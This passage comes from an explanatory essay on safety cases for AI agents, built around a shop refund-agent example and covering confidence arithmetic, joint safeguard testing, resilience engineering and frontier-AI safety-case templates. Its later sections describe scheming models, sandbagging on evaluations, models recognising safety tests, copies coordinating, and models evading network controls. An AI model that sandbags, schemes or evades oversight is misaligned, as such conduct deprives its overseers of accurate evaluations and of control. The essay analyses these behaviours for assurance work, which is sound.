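The same arithmetic applies to doubts about the safety case itself. These matter because a flawed argument may provide no protection at all. Suppose the owner is 95% confident in a case that puts the yearly risk below 1 in 1,000. If the case is wrong, a large loss could be anything up to certain, so the most the owner can guarantee is:

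$$P(\text{large loss}) \;\le\; 0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 1 \;\approx\; 0.051$$

The limit has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* (2007) that a proper risk assessment needs to quantify confidence in the claim, in addition to giving the number in the claim itself.

Barrett and colleagues calculated that each of seven components required 99.3% confidence if the components were independent. They got almost exactly the same requirement without assuming independence, by adding up the doubts about each component instead of multiplying the confidences. The two methods differ more at lower confidence. In their example, a company must detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. With illustrative confidences between 60% and 90%, multiplying gave an overall confidence of about 17%. Adding up the doubts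 gave a total above 100%, so the guaranteed confidence was zero.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the components of this claim aren't really independent, because detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down might all depend on the same people and budget. They also note that both methods, perversely, often give a more thorough case a lower score, because each extra claim adds some doubt.

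They propose getting the input probabilities from language models that play a panel of experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But if the models share errors as Kohli's judges did, their agreement would be weak evidence that an estimate is right.

Some authors try to raise confidence in a claim by giving two separate arguments, or "legs", for it, such as one based on testing and another on mathematical proof. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood compare this to the saying that two heads are better than one. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright observe that the informal argument for using several legs resembles the one for writing several versions of a program.

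A safety case may support one claim with two separate arguments, called legs, but these can also fail together. If each leg has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is 0.25% if they are independent, but could be as high as 5% if they are not. The shop owner might support a claim about refunds with tests and an audit of past payments. If the same language model decided which refunds were wrongful in both, a mistake it made repeatedly would undermine both legs.

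### The case against putting numbers on confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, report that Graydon and Holloway think numerical confidence estimates give a false sense of precision and have found counterexamples to several methods. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding up doubts for general use. Both calculations give very low confidence for large arguments and largely ignore how the argument works. Their new method distinguishes sub-claims that cover different situations from sub-claims that address the same situation in diverse ways. In the latter case, a second sub-claim can increase confidence.

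They argue that the counterexamples don't affect this method. Even if they are right, the method still needs people to supply the starting numbers, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as subjective judgements. They also cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster as a warning, where engineers worried about how seals would behave in the cold but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger. Words can mislead too, as when American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion.

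The critics are right that a figure such as "97% confident" is rarely useful by itself when its inputs are guesses. The calculations are more useful for finding what would have to be true for a safety limit to be met. For example, the shop's three safeguards meet the limit of 3 in 10,000 only if no more than about 3% of their failures share a cause. The owner can then try to find out whether this is true.

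### Testing safeguards together

Until there is evidence about how much the safeguards' failures overlap, the owner should claim no more than the best single safeguard can support, which is 1 in 100 here. The owner can use this bound without knowing the common causes of failure, but only with a sound estimate for that safeguard.

The owner can do better by putting the same simulated runs of wrongful refunds through all three safeguards. By the earlier rule that n clean trials support a limit of about 3/n, the test would support the required 3 in 10,000 if none of 10,000 runs got past all three. Testing each safeguard separately, with about 300 clean runs each, would support a limit of only 1 in 100 for each one. The filter and the spending check are software, so they can process 10,000 runs with little computing. The reviewer needs to see only the runs that get past both, mixed with ordinary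 refunds so that they don't stand out.

The simulated runs have to resemble real ones and be separate from each other, unlike the test runs in the OpenAI incident described earlier. One lesson in OpenAI's July 2026 technical report on that incident is that security controls must be independent of one another.

Random tests may also miss a rare shared cause of failure, so the owner should introduce such causes deliberately. For example, the owner could falsely mark a parcel as lost in an order record and see whether the spending check and the reviewer both accept it. If some safeguards are language models, Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find mistakes the models share.

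Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect shared mistakes without knowing the correct answers. The owner could ask two models separately whether a parcel arrived before 3 May, and then whether it arrived on or after 3 May. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must both be wrong on the same question. The check gives only a minimum number of shared mistakes, because it misses cases where both models consistently choose the same wrong date range.

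Once the owner finds a shared cause, the best remedy is usually to remove it. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design, rather than relying on chance to make their backups different. The shop's reviewer could read the customer's original email and the courier's own delivery record. A false entry by the agent would then no longer mislead both the reviewer and the spending check. If the payment company later agrees to enforce a refund cap, the shop would have a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone judging an email correctly.

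The owner would have to repeat the joint tests whenever a safeguard changes. For example, if the filter's supplier switches to the same model that runs the agent, the filter might do better in its own tests but start missing the emails that fool the agent.

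## Resilience engineering and systems that change after they are analysed

Repeating the tests after each change works only if the owner knows about the change. A supplier may announce a new filter, but no one will tell the owner when the reviewer starts approving small refunds without reading the requests. The stability assumption rules out such changes, but resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that took shape in the 2000s, starts from the view that working systems are always changing.

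### Why things usually go right

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts two ideas of safety. Under "Safety-I", a system is safe if few things go wrong, so investigators look for the part that failed and fix it. Under "Safety-II", safety is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so if a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, investigators should also study the 9,999 times it succeeded.

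They argue that Safety-I depends on two assumptions: that people can understand a system by taking it apart, and that each part either works or fails. They think both were reasonable for the industrial plants of the 1970s but are wrong for a hospital emergency department. Staff there constantly adjust to missing information, shortages and interruptions. These adjustments usually make things go right, but occasionally they cause failures. They also make work as done differ from work as imagined, which is the work that managers and procedures describe. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force, and clinicians who consulted them all would have no time for patients.

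This objection to decomposition is weaker than it first appears, because Hollnagel and colleagues accept that well-engineered systems such as aviation need little adjustment, and they recommend combining the two approaches. In the shop, the payment company's £200 limit either works or doesn't, but the reviewer and the language model are more like the hospital staff.

Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, lists four abilities that a resilient organisation needs. For the shop, they might mean the following:

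- *Respond:* the owner can cut off the agent's access from a phone, before the loss grows too large.
- *Monitor:* the owner watches for early signs of trouble, such as a rise in refunds to people who haven't complained.
- *Learn:* the owner studies ordinary refunds as well as losses, which are too rare to teach much.
- *Anticipate:* the owner plans for next year, when the supplier may retire the model.

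### Drift

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained why adjustments tend to lead in one direction. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a workplace as a space with boundaries, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the staff have more work than they will accept, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for less effort. As people try small changes in how they work, both pressures move them towards the boundary of safe operation.

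Safeguards can hide this drift, because breaching one has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable, and managers had put the crew under time pressure. The people responsible worked in different places and could not see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that if one more precaution had prevented the act that triggered such an accident, something else would probably have triggered it later.

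The shop's reviewer could drift in the same way. Suppose again that the shop has no refund cap and a run of wrongful refunds starts about once a year. If the filter and the spending check together miss at most 1 run in 100, the reviewer will face such a run at most once a century on average. After a few quiet months, the reviewer starts approving refunds below £100 without reading them, which saves an hour a day. The accounts look the same, but a run of £70 refunds would now get past the reviewer every time.

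Widening a safety margin may not help for long, because people tend to use it up, as drivers may with better brakes. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. Kroll and colleagues think conditions for disaster, including constant rush and a culture of "no bad news", are already common in the technology industry.

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, studies what happens when a system reaches its limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he calls a system brittle if its performance collapses at those limits, and describes three ways this happens. People may run out of capacity to respond, groups may work against each other while pursuing their own goals, or an organisation may stick to methods that no longer fit.

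The first of these could stop the shop's rule that the agent should leave strange emails for the owner from working. Suppose the agent forwards 30 emails a day and the owner can answer 40. Before Christmas it forwards 60 a day, so the backlog grows by 20 a day. After ten days there are 200 unanswered emails, and a new one waits five days. The owner will be tempted to tell the agent to forward fewer, even though more of the mail is unusual at that time.

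### FRAM: ordinary variations that combine

*The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) describes FRAM, a method for finding out how such adjustments combine. The analyst lists the functions an activity needs, describes how each one varies, looks for variations that could reinforce each other, and recommends how to manage them. A function is something that has to be done, such as approving a refund, whether a person, an organisation or a machine does it.

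The analyst describes each function by six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. *How to Build a FRAM Model* explains that the output of one function can supply any of the other five aspects of another. The model is made up of these links rather than a fixed sequence of steps.

A FRAM model of the shop's refunds for missing parcels needs at least three functions: the courier records deliveries, the agent answers complaints, and the reviewer approves refunds. The courier's record is a resource for the agent and the reviewer. Suppose the courier leaves a parcel with a neighbour at 9:00, and the customer complains at 10:00 that it hasn't come. The reviewer normally checks a refund request four hours after the agent makes it, or after two hours when in a hurry.

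| Conditions | Delivery appears in the record | Agent reads the complaint | Reviewer checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10:30 | 12:00 | No request to check | The agent tells the customer where the parcel is |
| Courier slow | 13:30 | 12:00 | 16:00 | The reviewer refuses the refund |
| Courier slow, agent fast | 13:30 | 11:00 | 15:00 | The reviewer refuses the refund |
| Courier slow, reviewer fast | 13:30 | 12:00 | 14:00 | The reviewer refuses the refund |
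| All three | 13:30 | 11:00 | 13:00 | The shop refunds a parcel that arrived |

No function has failed, and answering customers faster looks like an improvement. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with the way small pushes build up a large swing. People respond to pressure in regular ways, so the variations can coincide more often than they would by chance. If each variation occurred independently on one day in ten, all three would coincide on one day in 1,000. But if the courier, the owner and the reviewer are all reacting to the Christmas rush, the variations could coincide on as many as one day in ten.

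The owner could dampen the effect by delaying every refund for a missing parcel by a day, so that the courier has time to update its record. An analyst using STPA might find the same problem by asking what happens if the agent requests a refund too early. A FRAM analysis starts with how people do the work on a normal day, without first choosing a hazard. It doesn't provide a probability, though, and the analyst has to know about the reviewer's habits to include them.

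### The case describes a system that no longer exists

Resilience engineering suggests a serious objection to safety cases, which is that they may describe work as imagined rather than work as done. The owner's safety case describes a person reviewing every refund, but in the shop a person now reviews only the large ones. A reader could check every step of the argument and find nothing wrong with it.

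*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that agents make this problem worse. Traditional safety cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. An agent's model, prompts, tools and workflow can all change, AI tools may select or summarise the evidence, and changes may come too fast for people to revise the argument by hand. An agent that stores notes about past customers can also change its behaviour without anyone updating it.

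Experiments described earlier show that changing an agent's model or prompt can have large effects. In the tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams built on the most capable model had the largest safety gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so upgrading the model could make a team safer at one task and less safe at another. Adding three instructions to the prompt reversed the poor results of the clinic team that Paliskara and colleagues studied, and someone who deleted them while tidying the prompt could undo the gain. These experiments compared different models and prompts, so they don't show how often updates make agents in service more dangerous. Rasmussen's evidence about people who let safeguards lapse comes from older industries.

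Deciding how much evidence still applies after a change is hard. The method in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) does not transfer evidence from one deployment to another. If the owner revises the agent's instructions every month and treats each version as a new deployment, each version has only about 20,000 actions as evidence. If none of those actions fails, they support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 6,700 actions, whereas the shop needed 1 in 240 million.

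Some claims don't need to start again each month. Rewording the agent's greeting doesn't affect the payment company's £200 limit, so the tests of that limit still count. Evidence about the agent's judgement is much more easily invalidated, because even small changes in wording can change how a language model behaves. The owner can make the safety case more stable by relying on limits outside the agent, as long as someone checks that those limits are still in place.

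### Problems with resilience engineering

Nancy Leveson, who developed STAMP, co-edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods but is now a severe critic of Safety-II. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) objects that "things that go right" is too vague to be useful. Hollnagel had argued that a resilient organisation must be safe, because nothing can succeed and fail at the same time. Leveson replies that a chemical plant can meet its daily production target and release toxic chemicals on the same day. Similarly, the shop agent that refunds everybody has excellent complaint figures while giving away the owner's money. Leveson is right, and the owner still needs a list of losses to prevent.

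Leveson also denies that Safety-I describes what engineers do, since most industries have always tried to prevent accidents before they happen. Leveson thinks learning from success is dangerous, because a period without accidents makes people overconfident while the risk stays the same. That is a good reason not to treat a year without accidents as proof that the reviewer is working. It is a weaker objection to watching the reviewer on an ordinary day, which would reveal the shortcut before it caused any harm.

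Measurement is another weakness. Hollnagel says that no single number can represent resilience, and proposes rating each of the four abilities from "excellent" to "missing", using more detailed questions. The ratings could start a useful discussion in a company, but two owners could honestly rate the same shop differently, and a rating of "satisfactory" can't be converted into a probability of losing £50,000.

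Explanations based on resilience are also easier to give after an accident than before one. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that when an outcome emerges from temporary conditions, such as a nurse's headache, investigators have to reconstruct or infer the causes. Ordinary variations occur before almost any accident and on almost any uneventful day, so to show that drift predicts accidents, researchers would need to know how many ferries operated under similar pressures without capsizing.

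A regulator deciding whether to approve a new agent cannot yet observe work as done. A FRAM model drawn before deployment describes how people expect to work. The owner could run a trial in which a person reviews and sends every reply, but that person may behave very differently after six months without a problem.

### Safety cases that change with the system

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* proposed a way to deal with drift by managing safety throughout a system's life. Safety engineers link a dynamic safety case to measurements of the system in use, and revise the case when the measurements contradict it. Dynamic cases would bring AI safety cases closer to practice in other industries. Feakins and colleagues complain that cases for advanced models mostly argue that a finished model is ready for release, and give too little attention to how developers build it and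 what happens after release.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) applies the idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using cameras and a neural network. Operators might let it stray further from the centre line so that it clears the runway sooner. If nothing bad happens, they may not notice that they have reduced the safety margin. Denney and Pai call this "practical drift".

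Their remedy is to attach safety performance indicators to the case. Each indicator has a quantity to measure, a threshold, and a measurement period or number of events. UL 4600, the standard for driverless vehicles, also requires such indicators. In the aircraft example, one indicator allows no more than one sideways departure from the runway in a million taxi operations. Operators would need a long time to learn anything from that count, so Denney and Pai also propose indicators for individual safeguards, such as how often the system fails to disengage faulty vision software.

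The shop owner could test the reviewer by planting ten wrongful refund requests among the real ones each month. The threshold would be that the reviewer must catch at least nine. If the reviewer catches each one independently with the same probability, the indicator behaves as follows:

| Share of wrongful refunds the reviewer catches | Chance of falling below the threshold in a month |
|---|---|
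| 99% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 98.9% |

The owner would almost certainly notice within a month if the reviewer began missing half of the planted refunds. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 99% to 95%, the owner would take about a year on average to notice, although the reviewer would be missing five times as many wrongful refunds. The planted refunds must also resemble the ones the reviewer is likely to skip. If they are all for £190, a reviewer who ignores everything below £100 will still get a perfect score.

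Software can connect such results to the argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a framework that links monitors to the goals in a GSN diagram and keeps a confidence score for each goal. New results can strengthen, weaken or reopen a claim. Some of the links still require manual work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists wider obstacles, including too much incoming data, the difficulty of updating arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards. Monitors for agents exist, but *Beyond Component Testing* found that most papers propose local safeguards without connecting them to requirements and the evidence an auditor would need.

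A case that is easy to revise is also easy to weaken. If the reviewer catches only eight planted refunds, the owner could lower the threshold to eight and carry on. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a set of slides, describes the traditional view that if an argument needs updating after the system enters service, it was invalid to begin with. That view is too harsh when the shop has changed, but it is a useful warning against changing the argument to fit bad results. The owner should set the thresholds before deployment and have someone else approve any change to them.

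The owner should also decide in advance what happens when a threshold is crossed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the evidence for a deployment state which changes or observations require people to restrict the system or test it again. The shop's rules might be:

| Event | What happens until the owner resolves it |
|---|---|
| The model, tools or instructions change | The agent drafts replies and refunds, and a person sends them |
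| The reviewer catches fewer than nine of the ten planted refunds | The owner approves every refund |
| Refunds exceed £900 in a day, twice the usual total | The agent can't request refunds |
| A script changes more orders than expected | The agent can't run scripts |

A supplier can also use staged release, giving an update to a few customers first. Suppose it tries a new model in 30 of its 3,000 shops for a month. If the model has a fault that gives each shop a 10% chance of a large loss that month, the trial has a 96% chance of revealing it, and about three shops would have a large loss instead of the 300 expected if every shop got the model at once. But if the fault causes a large loss in one shop in 1,000 each year, the trial has only about a 1 in 400 chance of revealing it. A trial in June also gives little evidence of how the model will perform in the Christmas rush.

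### Noticing and recovering in time

Withdrawal rules depend on a claim that the owner will notice a problem and stop it before it does too much harm. This can be a proper claim in a safety case if the owner states how much time is available. Without a refund cap, the agent that refunds people who haven't complained pays out £4,200 a day. To keep the loss below £16,000, the owner needs:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}} \;<\; \frac{16{,}000}{4{,}200} \approx 3.8 \text{ days}$$

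An owner who checks the total every evening and takes a day to stop the agent would lose at most £8,400. If the owner skips weekends, a run that starts just after Friday's check can continue for four days and cost £16,800.

The owner can test this claim with drills, by simulating a run without warning the person on duty and timing the response. The case allows a 3 in 10,000 chance of a large refund loss in a year. If a run starts once a year and the safeguards miss 1 in 100, recovery can fail in at most 3% of the missed runs. By the earlier rule of 3/n, it would take about 100 drills without a failure to support that figure, or roughly two a week for a year. The drills should use the kinds of run that get past the safeguards, since these may also be harder to spot in the accounts.

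Recovery can still fail if everyone needs help at once. Suppose a faulty update reaches all 3,000 shops, only the supplier can stop the runs, and its 20 support staff can each help ten shops a day. The last shop would wait 15 days and lose £63,000. This could happen even if every shop had passed its own drills. It is an example of the saturation that Woods describes. Staged release reduces the danger by limiting how many shops can fail together.

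Some harm happens too fast for anyone to intervene. A script can scramble the order database in seconds, so the safety case can't rely on the owner stopping it in time. The owner can instead claim that they can restore last night's backup, which limits the damage to about a day's orders. This claim requires evidence that the backup works and that the agent can't alter it. The owner also has to notice the damage while a clean backup still exists. If the shop keeps backups for 14 days and a script corrupts a few addresses a day without anyone noticing, the owner may find after a month that every copy contains errors.

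Other harm, such as a leak of customers' addresses, can't be undone. Rasmussen noted that an accident may follow when people cross a boundary and cannot go back. In a case like this, the owner needs evidence that the agent can't send the addresses out, or that it can access only a few of them.

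## What the proposed AI safety-case templates take apart

The shop owner wants evidence that the agent can't send customers' addresses out of the shop. The first safety cases that researchers designed for advanced AI also rest on arguments that a system can't do some particular harm. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues define a "sketch" as a best guess at the argument for one particular system, and a "template" as a rough argument that developers can fill in for their own system. They admit that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for the most capable models. Even so, the sketches and templates show where researchers would divide the problem, and which of the five assumptions each division needs.

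### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework that much later work builds on. The framework's top claim is that a collection of AI models, other software and staff has an acceptably low chance, for example below 0.1%, of causing a catastrophe while in use. A catastrophe might mean billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths.

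The developer first lists unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.) The developer then divides the collection into subsystems, such as one agent and the program that monitors it, and argues that no subsystem will cause any of these outcomes alone. Finally, the developer considers what the subsystems could do together.

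There are four kinds of argument for a subsystem:

- *Inability:* it can't cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even if someone removed all its restrictions.
- *Control:* safeguards would prevent the outcome even if the AI system or its users tried to cause it.
- *Trustworthiness:* it could cause the outcome but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- *Deference:* AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge it to be safe.

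Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as AI became more capable. Trustworthiness relies heavily on the environment assumption, because the system has to keep behaving well in situations that nobody tested. It could fail on inputs too rare to appear in tests, or because users try harder than the testers did to make it misbehave.

The framework treats composition more carefully than most. If each of n subsystems had an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula, partly because developers react to failed attempts. Suppose a company withdraws every copy of its system as soon as it catches one serious attempt. If each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance c of being caught, and attempts continue until one or the other happens, then:

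$$P(\text{an attempt succeeds before the company catches one}) = \frac{s}{s+c}$$

For example, dishonest customers might keep trying to trick the shop agent into running a ruinous script. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the owner catches 20% of attempts, the risk that one succeeds is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%, however many customers try. If the owner ignored the failed attempts, the risk would rise to 63% over 100 attempts.

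The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a cheat who fails unnoticed may learn from the attempt. Clymer and colleagues, whose attacker is an AI system, suggest giving it some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds. The formula also fails if many copies attack at once, before anyone can react. Clymer and colleagues accept that assessing a thousand systems together is much harder than assessing one. Among other things, they suggest measuring how a group's dangerous abilities grow as its size increases from 10 systems to 100 and then 1,000, which would test the composition assumption directly.

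### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed a detailed inability argument with researchers from the UK government's AI institute. The argument is that a model can't give dangerous help to people who carry out cyberattacks. It uses the CAE notation, with a side-claim for each step that splits a claim into subclaims.

| Claim | How the template divides it | What the division requires |
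|---|---|---|
| The AI system poses no unacceptable risk | By type of danger, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | The list is complete, and risks that are acceptable separately are acceptable together |
| It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Into conventional and novel attacks | Nothing, because every attack is one or the other |
| It poses no unacceptable risk of conventional attacks | By attacker, method and target | The list includes the easiest dangerous attacks |
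| It can't help a technical non-expert attack vital infrastructure | Into finding weaknesses and exploiting them | Failure on test tasks means failure in real attacks |
| It performs poorly on the test tasks | By type of test, such as automated tests and trials with people | The tests bring out the model's full ability |

Goemans and colleagues develop only the cyber branch. They state the top claim in words rather than numbers because they don't think anyone can yet estimate such risks reliably. This makes the first division hard to check. The shop owner could add up three limits of 3 in 10,000 and compare the total with 1 in 1,000, but three risks that experts have each called "acceptable" can't be added up this way.

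The division into conventional and novel attacks covers every case, but the novel attacks are the hard part, because nobody can test a model's ability to carry out an attack that nobody has imagined. The template therefore requires evidence that the developer would notice a novel attack, revise the safety case and take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues raise two defeaters. The harm could happen before anyone responds, and a company has strong financial reasons not to withdraw its product. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model at all.

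The template reduces the problem of listing conventional attacks by concentrating on the easiest ones. If a model can't help a non-expert reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, it probably can't help with anything harder. But this reasoning works only if tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for AI as for people. A model might fail a beginner's exercise and still do well at some specialised part of a serious attack.

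The test tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. To set the pass mark, researchers need to know how people at different skill levels perform on the same exercises. But volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real criminals. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on.

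A low score is also evidence of inability only if the testers got the best out of the model. One success proves that a model has an ability, but a model with that ability may still fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The template assumes without support that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a capable model would score low. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

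The template mainly covers threats from people who use a model for help. In 2024, its authors considered threats from AI acting on its own to be speculative and left them for later research. A developer of agents would have to add a branch for those threats.

### What inability arguments avoid

An inability argument depends less on the environment assumption than any other kind of argument does. If a model can't write a working database script, it can't scramble the shop's database, whatever customers write to it. So the owner doesn't need a fair sample of next year's mail. Under Clymer and colleagues' definition, the claim is broad enough to hold even for a model running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

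However, the test must cover everything someone could add to the model. Extra training, better instructions or additional software can give a model new abilities after its release, and two agents together may do what neither can do alone. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety: the model should also fail at much easier versions of the dangerous task. A developer who relies on this margin replaces a claim about the environment with the claim that later improvements won't use up the margin.

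An inability argument also fails when the agent's job requires the same ability that could do harm. The shop agent has to write database scripts, so the owner can't argue that it is unable to write harmful ones. The owner could still make an inability argument about biological weapons by using a model that knows too little biology to help make one, since answering customers doesn't require that knowledge.

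In 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on models' inability to cause serious harm, and later ones to need other arguments as models gained more dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues thought that any AI able to do half the mental work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities they listed.

After the 2026 incident in which its models got around their network controls, OpenAI can no longer use an inability argument to claim that those models can't escape a restricted network. The incident is also evidence against a broader claim that they lack useful hacking skills, though their ability to help a novice and their ability to act alone need to be tested separately. It doesn't show that they can copy their own weights to another server or help make biological weapons.

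### Arguing that a model isn't scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, deal with AI systems that secretly pursue aims of their own. Their top claim is that such scheming is unlikely to cause a catastrophe at any time, including during training and testing. They divide the probability into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm from scheming}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

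With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the formula gives 1 in 1,000. Balesni and colleagues think any such numbers would currently be unreliable, and use the formula mainly to organise the argument. A developer could try to show that the model can't scheme, that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm by scheming, or that control measures would prevent such harm. The paper uses evidence that the model isn't inclined to scheme only to support these arguments, because Balesni and colleagues consider the science behind it too immature.

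To show inability, the developer draws a graph of the abilities that the harm requires and how they depend on one another, then tests the abilities and combines the results. The tests have to cover the whole graph or predict the missing results. The graph also has to include every relevant ability, which is the listing assumption again, applied to abilities instead of hazards. Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed procedure for making sure that the list of threats is complete.

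In their account, a model can scheme if it realises that someone with opposing goals is overseeing it and can act on that knowledge. It might comply for now, evade the oversight or try to change the overseer's goals. A safety case is easiest to defend when the model can scheme only by reasoning visibly in its output, where a monitor could detect it. A more capable model might disguise its reasoning or reason without writing anything down.

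In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought leading models were only on the verge of being able to reason this way. Since then, models have evaded restrictions in OpenAI's tests, and Google's Gemini has recognised a safety test. These examples make it harder to argue that leading models lack the necessary abilities, so the argument has to depend more on whether a model would scheme and how much harm it could do. Neither example proves that a model had secret aims.

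Sandbagging, where a model pretends it can't do a task, causes a problem for the whole safety case. One remedy is to train the model on examples of good performance and then test it on similar tasks, which makes sandbagging hard. This works only if the examples show the method the model is best at. Suppose a model is good at solving physics problems by writing simulations, but all the examples use algebra. After training, the model may switch to algebra, do badly and appear less capable than it is.

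Showing that a model is incapable of sandbagging would help with some tests, but this argument is circular when the tests measure the abilities that sandbagging requires.

Sandbagging can also make several arguments in a safety case fail together. Suppose a developer argues both that a model can't scheme and that it couldn't do serious harm if it did, and each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the arguments are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong. If half of each 10% comes from the possibility that the model is sandbagging on all the tests, that chance is at least 5%. Adding more tests of the same kind would do little to reduce it.

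The supporting evidence about how the model tends to behave depends much more on the environment. Developers could give the model fake opportunities to misbehave and see whether it takes them. These opportunities have to cover enough different situations, and developers have to rule out that the model behaves well only because it detects the test. Later training could also make the model more likely to scheme, so this evidence needs the stability assumption too.

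### Training by debate, with some errors allowed

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on a theory of training instead of test results. Its example is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper. Its developers then reset the data centre.

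The agent learns by debating. In the version they prefer, one AI system supports an answer by breaking it into sub-claims, and another estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true. A program that imitates human judgement decides the outcome, and both systems receive rewards. The aim is to design the game so that honest answers earn the most. The safety case makes four main claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
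|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | Proof that good play is feasible, and evidence that the agent hasn't avoided strategies that would earn more reward |
| Good play means that nearly all its answers are correct | Proof that a short debate gives the same result as an exhaustive one, and evidence that the judging is accurate |
| The share of errors stays low in use | Continued training on the agent's real work |
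| So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues don't think current techniques could make this a strong argument. In particular, nobody knows how to show that the agent hasn't held back during training. They leave some of the evidence boxes in their diagram empty.

The debate game has a composition problem of its own. A debater could use the same word in different senses in different sub-claims. Each sub-claim might be true but the conclusion false, and a judge who sees the sub-claims separately could miss the change in meaning. Some other forms of debate penalize this inconsistency, but the version in the sketch does not.

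Splitting the safety claim can still help organise research before anyone has shown that the sub-claims would be enough to establish safety. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how a UK government team uses safety cases to divide a broad claim into problems that researchers can work on in parallel.

The fourth claim is unusual because it allows the agent to make mistakes. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and successful sabotage requires 30 bad actions. The average run contains 10. If errors are independent, a run has only about a 1 in 4 million chance of containing 30. Without independence, the average guarantees much less:

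$$P(\text{at least 30 bad actions}) \;\le\; \frac{10{,}000 \times 0.001}{30} = \frac{1}{3}$$

An agent could reach this limit by behaving perfectly in two runs out of three and taking 30 bad actions in the other. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors in each run, not just on the average over many runs. Continued training should discourage clusters of errors, but only if the debates detect them. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues note that copies of the same model might still coordinate without exchanging messages.

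The sketch calls a setting "low-stakes" if the greatest damage from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next correction, is small compared with what is at stake. The shop's refunds can meet this test. If the agent makes 20 refund decisions of up to £200 each before someone corrects it, it can lose at most £4,000. The scripts fail the test because a single one could cost more than £50,000. In such high-stakes settings, the third and fourth claims fail, and the sketch offers only early ideas for replacing them.

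### Starting from the whole setting

Researchers at York begin with the people and organisations around the AI. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose an argument that is "balanced, integrated and grounded", with three levels:

1. *Ethics:* the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom are fairly distributed among everyone the system affects.
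2. *System:* the whole system is safe enough throughout its life, both inside and outside the conditions it was designed for.
3. *Model:* each AI model meets the safety requirements that the system level sets for it.

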